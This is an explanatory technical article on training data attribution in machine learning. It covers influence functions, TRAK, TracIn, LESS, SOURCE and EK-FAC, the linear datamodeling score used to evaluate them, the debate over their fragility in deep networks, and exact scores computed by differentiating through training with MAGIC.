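# Data attribution with higher-order gradients, and attribution scores as rewards

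## What data attribution estimates and how an estimate is tested

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to individual training examples, such as a labelled photograph or a passage of text. It estimates how the model would behave if an example had not been in its training data, and gives each example a positive or negative score for its effect. Researchers have used these scores to find mislabelled data, explain odd predictions and decide what to train on next. More recently, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used them as rewards in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, where one language model writes training texts for another and each text receives a reward based on its estimated effect.

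To measure how one training example affects a model, one can delete the example, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large training set is impractical because each one requires a full training run. Attribution methods therefore estimate the effect, mostly with calculus. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to two statistics papers, by Jaeckel in 1972 and Hampel in 1974.

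### From training data to one number

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) numbers the training examples from 1 to n and gives each example i a data weight w_i. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example, and w_i multiplies the loss of example i. A weight of 1 is normal training, a weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. The n weights form a vector w, and in normal training w is the vector of all ones, written **1**.

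The learning algorithm A takes the weights and returns a trained model A(w), that is, a set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Everything else about training, such as the architecture and the number of steps, is a fixed part of A. A measurement φ then reads a single number off the trained model, for example its loss on one test text. Putting the two together gives a function that runs straight from data weights to the measurement:

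f(w) = φ(A(w))

In linear regression, A finds the line with the smallest weighted squared error, φ might be the squared error at one test point, and f has an explicit formula. For a neural network, f has no such formula, so computing it at a new w means training the network again.

In practice, an example is either in the training set or out of it, but a function defined only for those two cases has no slope, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Fractional weights give the function a slope by letting each example's weight vary continuously between 0 and 1.

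The gradient of a function of many variables is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It uses the first average in place of the current gradient and divides each parameter's step by the square root of the second, so that parameters with persistently large gradients do not take outsized steps.

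With both SGD and Adam, w_i multiplies the gradient of example i whenever that example appears in a batch. A small change to w_i changes the update at that step, and the changed parameters then affect every later step.

### The first-order prediction

Suppose someone knows the slope of f with respect to every data weight at normal training. A straight-line extrapolation then predicts the measurement for any other weights:

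f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + ∇f(**1**) · (w − **1**)

Here ∇f(**1**) is the gradient of f at normal training, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) call this kind of gradient a metagradient when it is taken with respect to any choice made before training starts, such as the data weights or learning rates. Entry i of ∇f(**1**) is the exact score of example i. An attribution score is any estimate of how much one example affects the measurement, whether or not it is exact in this sense. Classical influence functions estimate the same derivative using the inverse of the Hessian, and assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss.

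Setting w_i to 0 removes example i. Then w_i − 1 is −1, so the predicted change in the measurement is minus the score. A positive score therefore means that more weight on the example raises the measurement. If the measurement is a test loss, an example with a positive score is harmful. But Thrush and colleagues maximise their measurement, so for them a high score is good. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Koh and colleagues define influence as the effect of taking weight away, and note in a footnote that statisticians usually mean the effect of adding it.

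In a small example, the model is a single parameter θ that minimises the weighted squared distance to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the measurement is θ itself. The solution is the weighted mean, which is 4 when every weight is 1. At those weights, the derivative of the mean with respect to the weight of a value x is (x − 4)/4, so the value 10 has a score of 1.5. The predicted change in the mean from removing 10 is therefore −1.5. The mean of the remaining values is 2, so the actual change is −2. The prediction has the right sign but is too small.

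| Value removed | Score | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | +1.50 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The derivative is correct, but it changes with the weight. When the value 10 has weight w, the slope of the mean is 24/(3 + w)², which rises from 1.5 at w = 1 to about 2.7 at w = 0. The prediction uses the slope at w = 1 for the whole step, while the actual change depends on the slope at every weight between 1 and 0. Even an exact score can therefore mispredict the effect of removal, because it is the derivative at the starting point and removal is a large step from there.

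The gap between the predicted and actual change shrinks as the dataset grows. With n values instead of four, the prediction for one removal is (n − 1)/n of the actual change, so with 10,000 values it is 0.01% too small. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) proved that, for smooth problems with a well-behaved solution, the error in the predicted parameters shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n if the number of examples left out stays fixed. Deep networks generally do not meet those conditions, so the accuracy of the straight-line prediction has to be tested by experiment.

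### One example, a random subset, a related group

The first-order prediction for removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their scores. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, state the assumption that removing a set has roughly the same effect as removing each member separately and adding up the results. In the example above, the predicted change in the mean from removing both 1 and 10 is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, but the actual change is −1.5.

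A straight-line prediction should be most accurate when only one example is removed, because that is the smallest possible removal. But the effect of removing one example is tiny, which makes the prediction hardest to check. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that the noise from random initial parameters and random batches often overshadows the influence of an individual example. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions, has the same problem. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal from one sample as extremely weak compared with the noise, so its experiments also remove 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples each, with 32 retraining runs per subset.

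Random subsets are large enough that removing one has a measurable effect. They also draw evenly from the data, and Koh and colleagues expect the parameters to stay close to their original values even when the random share removed is not negligible. That expectation does not extend to related groups, such as all the texts from one website or a cluster of near-copies. Removing one near-copy may change almost nothing, since the model can still learn the same thing from the others, but removing the whole cluster changes a great deal. Adding up the small scores of the individual copies would miss this larger effect.

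### The average over runs and the single model

Training the same network twice on the same data normally gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. The counterfactual question can therefore mean either what a new model would do, on average, if trained without the example, or what this particular model would have done without it.

Most earlier work took up the average. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the outcome of training as a random variable and say outright that they study classes of models and not particular ones. For this setting Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂(w) into two parts:

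E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

E is the average over training randomness. The first term is the reducible error, the distance between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can reduce. The second is the irreducible error, the variation of individual runs around their average. No method that uses only the data can remove it, because the data are the same in every run.

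Single-model attribution fixes the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that f(w) has one value for each w and the irreducible error is zero. An example with weight 0 keeps its place in its batch but contributes nothing, so the order of the other examples doesn't change. Single-model attribution is the natural choice for someone asking why a particular model behaves as it does, while someone deciding whether to license a data source for next year's model probably cares about the average over training runs. A perfect single-model method would serve both, since averaging its predictions over many random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) gives the average behaviour, but a perfect predictor of the average may still be wrong about any one model.

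Averaging a model's output over training runs can miss some effects of removing a training example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small regression models many times and compared the distributions of their outputs with and without particular examples. The example whose removal changed the distribution most shifted the mean only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs. Removing a different example shifted the mean most.

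### The retraining test and the linear datamodeling score

The proper way to test an attribution method is to remove data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in the measurement with the predicted one. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) argued for this retraining test in *TRAK* because the usual alternatives are less reliable. Researchers often just checked whether the top-scoring examples seemed relevant, which is subjective, and two pictures can look alike without one having influenced how the model treats the other. They also judged methods by their success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, but that may depend too much on the details of the task.

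Park and colleagues turned the retraining test into a standard metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is computed for a given attribution method and learning algorithm.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Some experimenters keep half the data in each subset, others drop as little as 1%.
2. Train on each subset and record the measurement. For average behaviour, train several times per subset with different seeds and take the mean. For single-model attribution, keep the original initial parameters and data order.
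3. Predict each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples that stayed in the subset. (Subtracting the scores of the removed examples gives the same figures up to a constant.)
4. Rank the subsets by real measurement and again by predicted measurement, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks, known as the Spearman correlation.
5. Repeat for many measurements, usually the losses on different test examples, and average.

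An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order for every measurement, and guessing would give 0. Park and colleagues consider 100 to 500 retrained models enough to estimate the LDS. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, with several seeds for each, and up to 2,000 test examples. Quirke and colleagues retrained the small language model GPT-2 400 times and averaged over 50 test items.

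When the target is the average over runs, the training noise that makes single removals hard to check also affects the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. The measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of runs per subset. They estimated λ from large banks of retrained models, including 12,000 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The median λ over test examples was 3.43 for that classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two fine-tuned language models.

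At λ = 3.43, a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would get a correlation of about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Drawing more subsets does not help, because each measurement is still just as noisy. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the disagreement between runs on the same subset and subtract it, which takes only two runs per subset. They also correct a bias in the rank correlation that occurs when there are few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets worked as well as 96 without it. A low published LDS may therefore be partly due to the test as well as the method, and scores from tests that use different numbers of runs or remove different shares of the data are not directly comparable.

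### What the score leaves out

The LDS depends only on order. In the example of the mean, removing any two of the four values changes the mean by exactly twice the predicted amount, but the LDS is still 1 because the predictions rank all six pairs correctly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves order, so it cannot show whether predicted changes have the right size. Quirke and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation, which takes account of the spacing between values, but multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change it either. In experiments on real data, Koh and colleagues removed groups of examples from the training sets of simple classifiers. The predicted and real effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were often far too small.

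A high LDS also doesn't show that any individual score is accurate. If each subset holds half of 50,000 images, the prediction for a subset is the sum of 25,000 scores, so a large error in one typical score barely changes the ranking of the subsets.

The subsets are also chosen at random, whereas people who use attribution usually remove the examples with the most extreme scores. Ilyas and colleagues found that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, deleting fewer than 200 training images chosen for that test image (0.4% of the training set) was enough to make the model misclassify it. A random draw of 200 would include, on average, fewer than one of the chosen images. In economics, *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reports that dropping less than 1% of the sample, chosen for its effect, can reverse some findings of high-profile studies, even when the standard errors,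 which measure uncertainty from random sampling, are small.

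## Approximate scores from gradients and curvature

The classical way to estimate a score uses only the final parameters, not the path that training took to reach them. It calculates how those parameters would change if one example counted slightly more.

### The influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the weighted sum of the losses, Σ w_j ℓ_j(θ), where ℓ_j is the loss on example j. At a minimum the gradient of this sum is zero:

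Σ w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ) = 0

If w_i changes a little, θ has to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to w_i at normal training gives one term for the new weight and one for the movement of θ:

∇ℓ_i(θ) + H · dθ/dw_i = 0

Here H is the Hessian of the summed training loss. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dw_i = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i(θ), and the chain rule converts it into a change in the measurement:

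score of example i = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

This is the influence function, and the technique is called implicit differentiation. For the four values 1, 2, 3 and 10, let the loss on a value x be half its squared distance from θ. The total loss is smallest at θ = 4. Each value adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 4. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the formula gives 6/4 = 1.5, the same score as before.

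The training gradient ∇ℓ_i is the pull of example i on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula into deep learning, and they describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. They also tried leaving it out, in a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then looked helpful, although many of them were harmful. (Their version averages the training loss instead of summing it and multiplies by 1/n at the end, which comes to the same thing.)

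### Why deep networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions because its loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped everywhere), but deep networks generally meet none of them.

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Retraining from scratch without an example may therefore produce quite different parameters, while the formula describes only a small change from the original ones.

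Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. The gradient is then not zero, so the equation at the start of the derivation does not hold. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

Finally, if some combination of parameters can change without affecting the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse.

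The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the common loss functions G has no negative curvature. Adding a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, known as damping, then guarantees an inverse:

score of example i ≈ −∇φ(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

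Here I is the identity matrix. Damping makes the formula usable, but it also changes what the formula estimates, because it restricts movement along the flat directions.

### Koh and Liang: solving without the inverse

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoid forming it by approximating the vector s = H⁻¹∇φ with repeated Hessian-vector products. Each product uses the Hessian of one example's loss and takes about as much computation as one gradient. Because s depends on the measurement but not on the training example, it can be reused for every example, and each score, −s · ∇ℓ_i, then requires only one training gradient and one dot product.

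They find s in two ways. The conjugate gradient method finds it as the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − ∇φᵀt, but every iteration goes through the whole training set. An algorithm called LiSSA uses less compute by sampling the data. It starts with an estimate r = ∇φ and repeatedly replaces r with ∇φ + (I − H̃)r, where H̃ is the Hessian on one random example or a small batch. If the loss is suitably scaled, the estimates settle around s = H⁻¹∇φ. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 iterations gave accurate scores.

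In larger networks, LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations and must be rerun for each new measurement. Stopping early makes the solution less precise, particularly in directions of low curvature, where the estimates converge slowly.

### EK-FAC: curvature in small factors

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled the damped formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million parameters. The paper's method, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), replaces G with a matrix that takes little compute to invert.

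The method first treats each layer separately, which drops all interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G still has a trillion entries. At each position in a text, the gradient for those weights is the product of the layer's input vector a and the gradient s at the layer's output. Instead of the full block, the method computes two matrices with a million entries each, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ. It then combines them as if a and s were statistically independent. Inverting the combination only requires inverting these two matrices.

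The eigenvalue correction partly makes up for the crude independence assumption. The two small matrices define a set of directions in weight space. EK-FAC keeps those directions but remeasures the curvature along each one from whole gradients. Damping adds λ to each measured curvature, and Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average curvature.

They also restrict the calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, and treat the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this simplification on a model with about 1.6 million parameters in these layers, using scores from conjugate gradients as the reference. Agreement with the reference was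 0.612 when both kinds of layer were included and 0.523 with the MLP layers alone. Leaving out the attention layers therefore makes the approximation worse, though the scores differ substantially from the reference even when both are included.

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. After that, each query (a measurement whose influential examples one wants to find) needs only a few matrix multiplications to compute s. The bottleneck is then the training gradients. Computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive implementation would repeat this for every query.

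Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this problem. In one, they kept only the 10,000 training sequences with the most word overlap with the query, which can miss sequences related to the query only in meaning. In the other, they compressed the s vectors of many queries, held hundreds of them in memory, and computed each training gradient once for all of them. For most of their analyses they scanned at least 10 million sequences, only a fraction of the corpus.

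### TRAK: random projections

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, shrinks the gradients themselves. For a classifier, it starts from the margin log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It computes the gradient of the margin for each training example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand or so while roughly preserving dot products. Writing g_i for the shortened gradient of example i and g for that of the test example, the score for one model is

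gᵀ (Σ g_j g_jᵀ)⁻¹ g_i · (1 − p_i)

The small matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian. The last factor is near zero for examples that the model classifies correctly with confidence, so their scores are small. TRAK repeats the calculation for several models trained on random subsets of the data and averages over them. The shortened gradients are small enough to store, so a new query doesn't require another pass through the training set.

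The method treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are these gradients, estimates the effect of leaving out an example without refitting that model, and projects the gradients to fewer dimensions, which loses detail. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that the leave-one-out estimate adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, but highly influential examples still stand out from uninfluential ones. Projecting to too few dimensions can erase that distinction. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so the results may not hold for large networks fine-tuned on small datasets.

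### TracIn and LESS: gradient dot products

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single SGD step on example i with learning rate η, which moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ_i. To first order, the measurement changes by −η∇φ · ∇ℓ_i. Adding up these changes over training gives an estimate of the example's total effect. Since nobody stores every step of a long run, the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints c:

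score of example i ≈ −Σ η_c ∇φ(θ_c) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_c)

TracIn omits the minus sign, so a positive score means a lower test loss. This checkpoint-based version assumes that training visits every example once between checkpoints, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

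More seriously, the sum leaves out how later training alters the effect of an earlier step. If the four-value example starts at θ = 4 with a learning rate of 0.1, and every step uses all four values, the value 10 pulls θ up by 0.6 per step. TracIn adds 0.6 to that value's score each time. But each later step removes 40% of any displacement from the minimum, so the true derivative levels off at 1.5 while TracIn's estimate grows for as long as training continues. This doesn't change the ranking of the examples when there is only one parameter, but it can when there are many, because training corrects displacements quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones.

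*LESS* (2024) adapts TracIn to choosing examples for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests. It replaces the dot product with a cosine, which compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

LESS score of example i = Σ η_c cos(∇φ(θ_c), Γ_i(θ_c))

Here φ is the loss on examples of the target task, Γ_i is the update that the Adam optimiser would make for example i, and η_c is the average learning rate around checkpoint c. A high score means the example's update should lower the target loss. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cosine stops examples from dominating just because their gradients are large, since gradient size depends on the length of the answer. LESS ranks a pool of candidates by this score and keeps the top 5%. Because of the cosine, the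 scores no longer estimate the size of any change in the measurement. They can be used to choose between examples, but adding them up doesn't predict the effect of removing a group.

### SOURCE: unrolling in segments

SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, puts the missing correction back without following every step. An exact calculation would multiply the effect of example i at one step by a factor I − ηH for each step that came after it. SOURCE instead cuts training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and average Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the many factors then collapse into one formula for the movement that example i causes:

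−(I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Each segment multiplies any parameter change from an earlier segment by exp(−ηKH). This factor is close to zero in directions of high curvature, so earlier changes mostly disappear there, but it is close to one in flat directions, where they persist.

The table shows the methods' results for the value 10 in the running example, with a TracIn checkpoint at every step and a single SOURCE segment.

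| Training steps | Exact score | Influence function | TracIn | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 60 | 1.50 |

The influence function is accurate once training has converged but too high before then. SOURCE is close to the correct value after ten steps. Its formula also behaves much like a damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps. Damping therefore imitates the effect of short training, which stops before the parameters have converged along low-curvature directions.

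For real networks, SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature and averages it over checkpoints. This multiplies the compute needed for EK-FAC influence functions by the number of checkpoints, which was six in most of the experiments. The experiments covered regression, image and text classification, and GPT-2. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS on the standard tasks than TracIn, TRAK or EK-FAC influence functions, though the GPT-2 comparison didn't include TRAK. The advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. When the experimenters stopped training after three epochs on data with corrupted labels, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well when a model trained on one dataset and then another, because it can follow the effect of an example from the first stage through the second.

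| Method | Main assumptions | Work per training example | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Training reached a minimum, or damping makes up for it | One gradient | A new linear solve, often thousands of Hessian-vector products |
| EK-FAC | The same, with independent layers | One gradient, shared by a batch of queries | One gradient and a few matrix multiplications, after a single fit |
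| TRAK | The network is nearly linear in its parameters | One projected gradient per model, stored | One projected gradient per model |
| TracIn | Later steps don't alter earlier effects | One gradient per checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint |
| LESS | The same, and only direction matters | One projected gradient per checkpoint, stored | One gradient per target example and checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within a segment | One gradient per checkpoint | One gradient and matrix multiplications for each segment |

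### The fragility debate

Koh and Liang found some evidence that influence functions still work when their assumptions don't hold. They trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters for 500,000 iterations, and it had not converged. For the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence on a test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined how far that result extends. On a small dataset of flower measurements, they could compute the exact Hessian, which ruled out errors from approximate solvers. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered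 the correlation. On handwritten digits, the ordinary correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.95 in the small network to 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Results were better on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where most correlations for the highest-loss test images were above 0.6.

For ImageNet, with its 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. We can conclude little about influence functions from this, because when they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of one missing training image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited such experiments and examined the validation procedures, starting with models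 that do meet the convexity assumptions.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offered a different explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They split the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, caused by the straight-line approximation and the imperfect solver. The other three come from comparing the formula with the wrong experiment. Retraining starts from fresh parameters while the formula starts from the trained ones, damping in the formula keeps the parameters near their trained values, and retraining an unfinished model partly measures the effect of more training. These three mismatches accounted for most of the gap in their experiments on neural networks.

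They then defined the experiment that the damped formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response. Starting from the trained parameters θ_s, it finds the θ that minimises

Σ D_j(θ, θ_s) + ε ℓ_i(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. D_j, a Bregman divergence, is zero when the output on example j stays the same and grows as the output moves away from its original value. The second term changes the weight of example i by ε, so ε = −1 corresponds to removal. The third keeps the parameters close to their old values. With ε = 0 the solution is θ_s, whether or not training had converged, and the derivative at that point is exactly −(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ_i. The procedure therefore measures how the finished model would change if one pushed it to fit example i less well while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

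Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several networks. The table shows the correlation between the influence estimates and the real change in test loss for three of the networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
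| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations over twenty deletions are noisy, and random examples have smaller effects than the influential ones Basu and colleagues selected, so the correlations in the retraining columns are probably too low. They still differ from the last column by more than noise could explain.

Whether influence functions are still useful depends on the task. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled or influential examples doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining, so the proximal response may work just as well. But estimating it accurately is not enough to predict what a model trained on different data would do. Grosse and colleagues accept this limit. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training, and leave open how well the proximal response captures the training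 effects that matter.

### Evidence from language models

Much of the evidence for EK-FAC on language models concerns the quality of the approximation. On a model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the proximal response about as well as LiSSA. Both beat a plain gradient dot product, whose top-ranked training sequences had no noticeable relationship with the query. This is good evidence that curvature matters, but it doesn't show that removing the top sequences would change the model as predicted.

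Methods that follow the training trajectory usually treat training as plain SGD, even when the model was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption introduces a large error. AdamW keeps running averages that carry the effect of one example into later steps, and it divides by past gradient sizes, which changes the direction of the update. The paper derives a version that follows AdamW's real updates, and compares both versions with the actual effect of leaving an example out of a single training step and replaying the rest of the run.

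| Model and data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, assuming SGD | Rank correlation, following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction roughly doubled most of the correlations, but for Llama, the learning rate mattered about as much as the correction. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, so the linear approximation of it is less accurate, and the errors build up over the remaining steps. Scores that are accurate at a very low learning rate may therefore not be accurate in ordinary fine-tuning.

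The approximations that need little compute are still practical for searching large datasets, where a rough ranking can narrow millions of examples to a few worth inspecting. They are much worse at predicting the results of retraining. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the instruction-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, TRAK and EK-FAC ranked the outcomes no better than chance, although predicting one particular run is harder than predicting the average.

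## Exact scores by differentiating through the training run

The methods above either leave out the path that training took or reduce it to a few checkpoints or segments. But training is a long series of small updates, and if each update is smooth, the whole run has a derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom compute this derivative through every step with an algorithm called MAGIC, which returns the exact score of every training example. They call the result the exact influence function.

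MAGIC uses automatic differentiation, which breaks a computation into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives with the chain rule. Ordinary training uses it to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. MAGIC applies the technique to the whole training run, with the data weights as the input and the measurement as the output.

### Why second derivatives appear

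One SGD step on the batch B_t, with learning rate η_t, is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t Σ_{i∈B_t} w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

The parameters θ_t appear twice on the right, once on their own and once inside the gradient. Suppose an earlier example shifted θ_t by a small amount d. The shift passes directly into θ_{t+1}, but it also changes the gradient, and the change in a gradient is a second derivative multiplied by d. The new parameters therefore shift by

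(I − η_t H_t) d

where H_t is the Hessian of the weighted batch loss at step t. Software finds a gradient with a backward pass through the network, so differentiating the update means making a backward pass over a backward pass, as Engstrom and colleagues describe it.

These second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters are the "higher-order gradients" in exact attribution. The score itself is a first derivative with respect to the data weights. Second derivatives with respect to those weights are a separate quantity that describes how examples interact.

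As in Koh and Liang's method, the calculation never stores H_t and uses only its product with one vector at a time. To get H_t v, one takes the dot product of the batch gradient with v and differentiates the resulting number, treating v as a constant. For example, if the loss is a²b, the gradient is (2ab, a²). Its dot product with v = (p, q) is 2abp + a²q, and the gradient of that is (2bp + 2aq, 2ap). Multiplying v by the full matrix of second derivatives gives the same result. The method is exact, and Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, credit it to a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter.

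### The backward recursion

Differentiating a training run forwards means changing one data weight slightly and following the effect through every later step. This takes a separate pass for each example, and the instruction-tuning data in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment has about 300,000 examples. Going backwards takes one pass for all of them, because their effects are all on the same measurement.

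Ilyas and Engstrom write s_t for the optimiser's state, which is everything it carries from one step to the next. For plain SGD, the state is just the parameters. An update function h_t turns s_t and the weighted batch gradient into s_{t+1}. The backward pass tracks a sensitivity Δ_t, the gradient of the final measurement with respect to s_t. It describes how a small change to s_t would change the measurement if training then continued with the same batches.

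1. Start at the end of training, where the sensitivity is the gradient of the measurement: Δ_T = ∇φ(s_T).
2. Move back one step at a time, from t = T − 1 to 0. At each step, load the state s_t and its batch, recompute the update h_t, and take its dot product with Δ_{t+1}, treating Δ_{t+1} as a constant.
   - The gradient of this number with respect to the data weights is c_t, the contribution that the weights make through step t.
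   - Its gradient with respect to s_t is Δ_t, the sensitivity one step earlier.
3. Add up the contributions. The sum c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1} is the metagradient, and entry i is the exact score of example i.

Using the dot product reduces the computation because automatic differentiation takes little compute for functions with a single output, however many inputs they have. The algorithm never builds the matrix that relates each entry of s_{t+1} to each entry of s_t. It needs the states in reverse order, and MAGIC recomputes most of them with a scheme called REPLAY instead of storing them all.

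For SGD both gradients have simple formulas. An example in the batch at step t contributes

c_{t,i} = −η_t ∇ℓ_i(θ_t) · Δ_{t+1}

and an example outside the batch contributes nothing. The sensitivity moves back by one Hessian-vector product:

Δ_t = (I − η_t H_t) Δ_{t+1}

Substituting the second formula into the first, step after step, gives the score of an example that training used once, at step t:

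score of example i = −η_t ∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

An example that appears in several epochs gets one such term per appearance, and its score is their sum.

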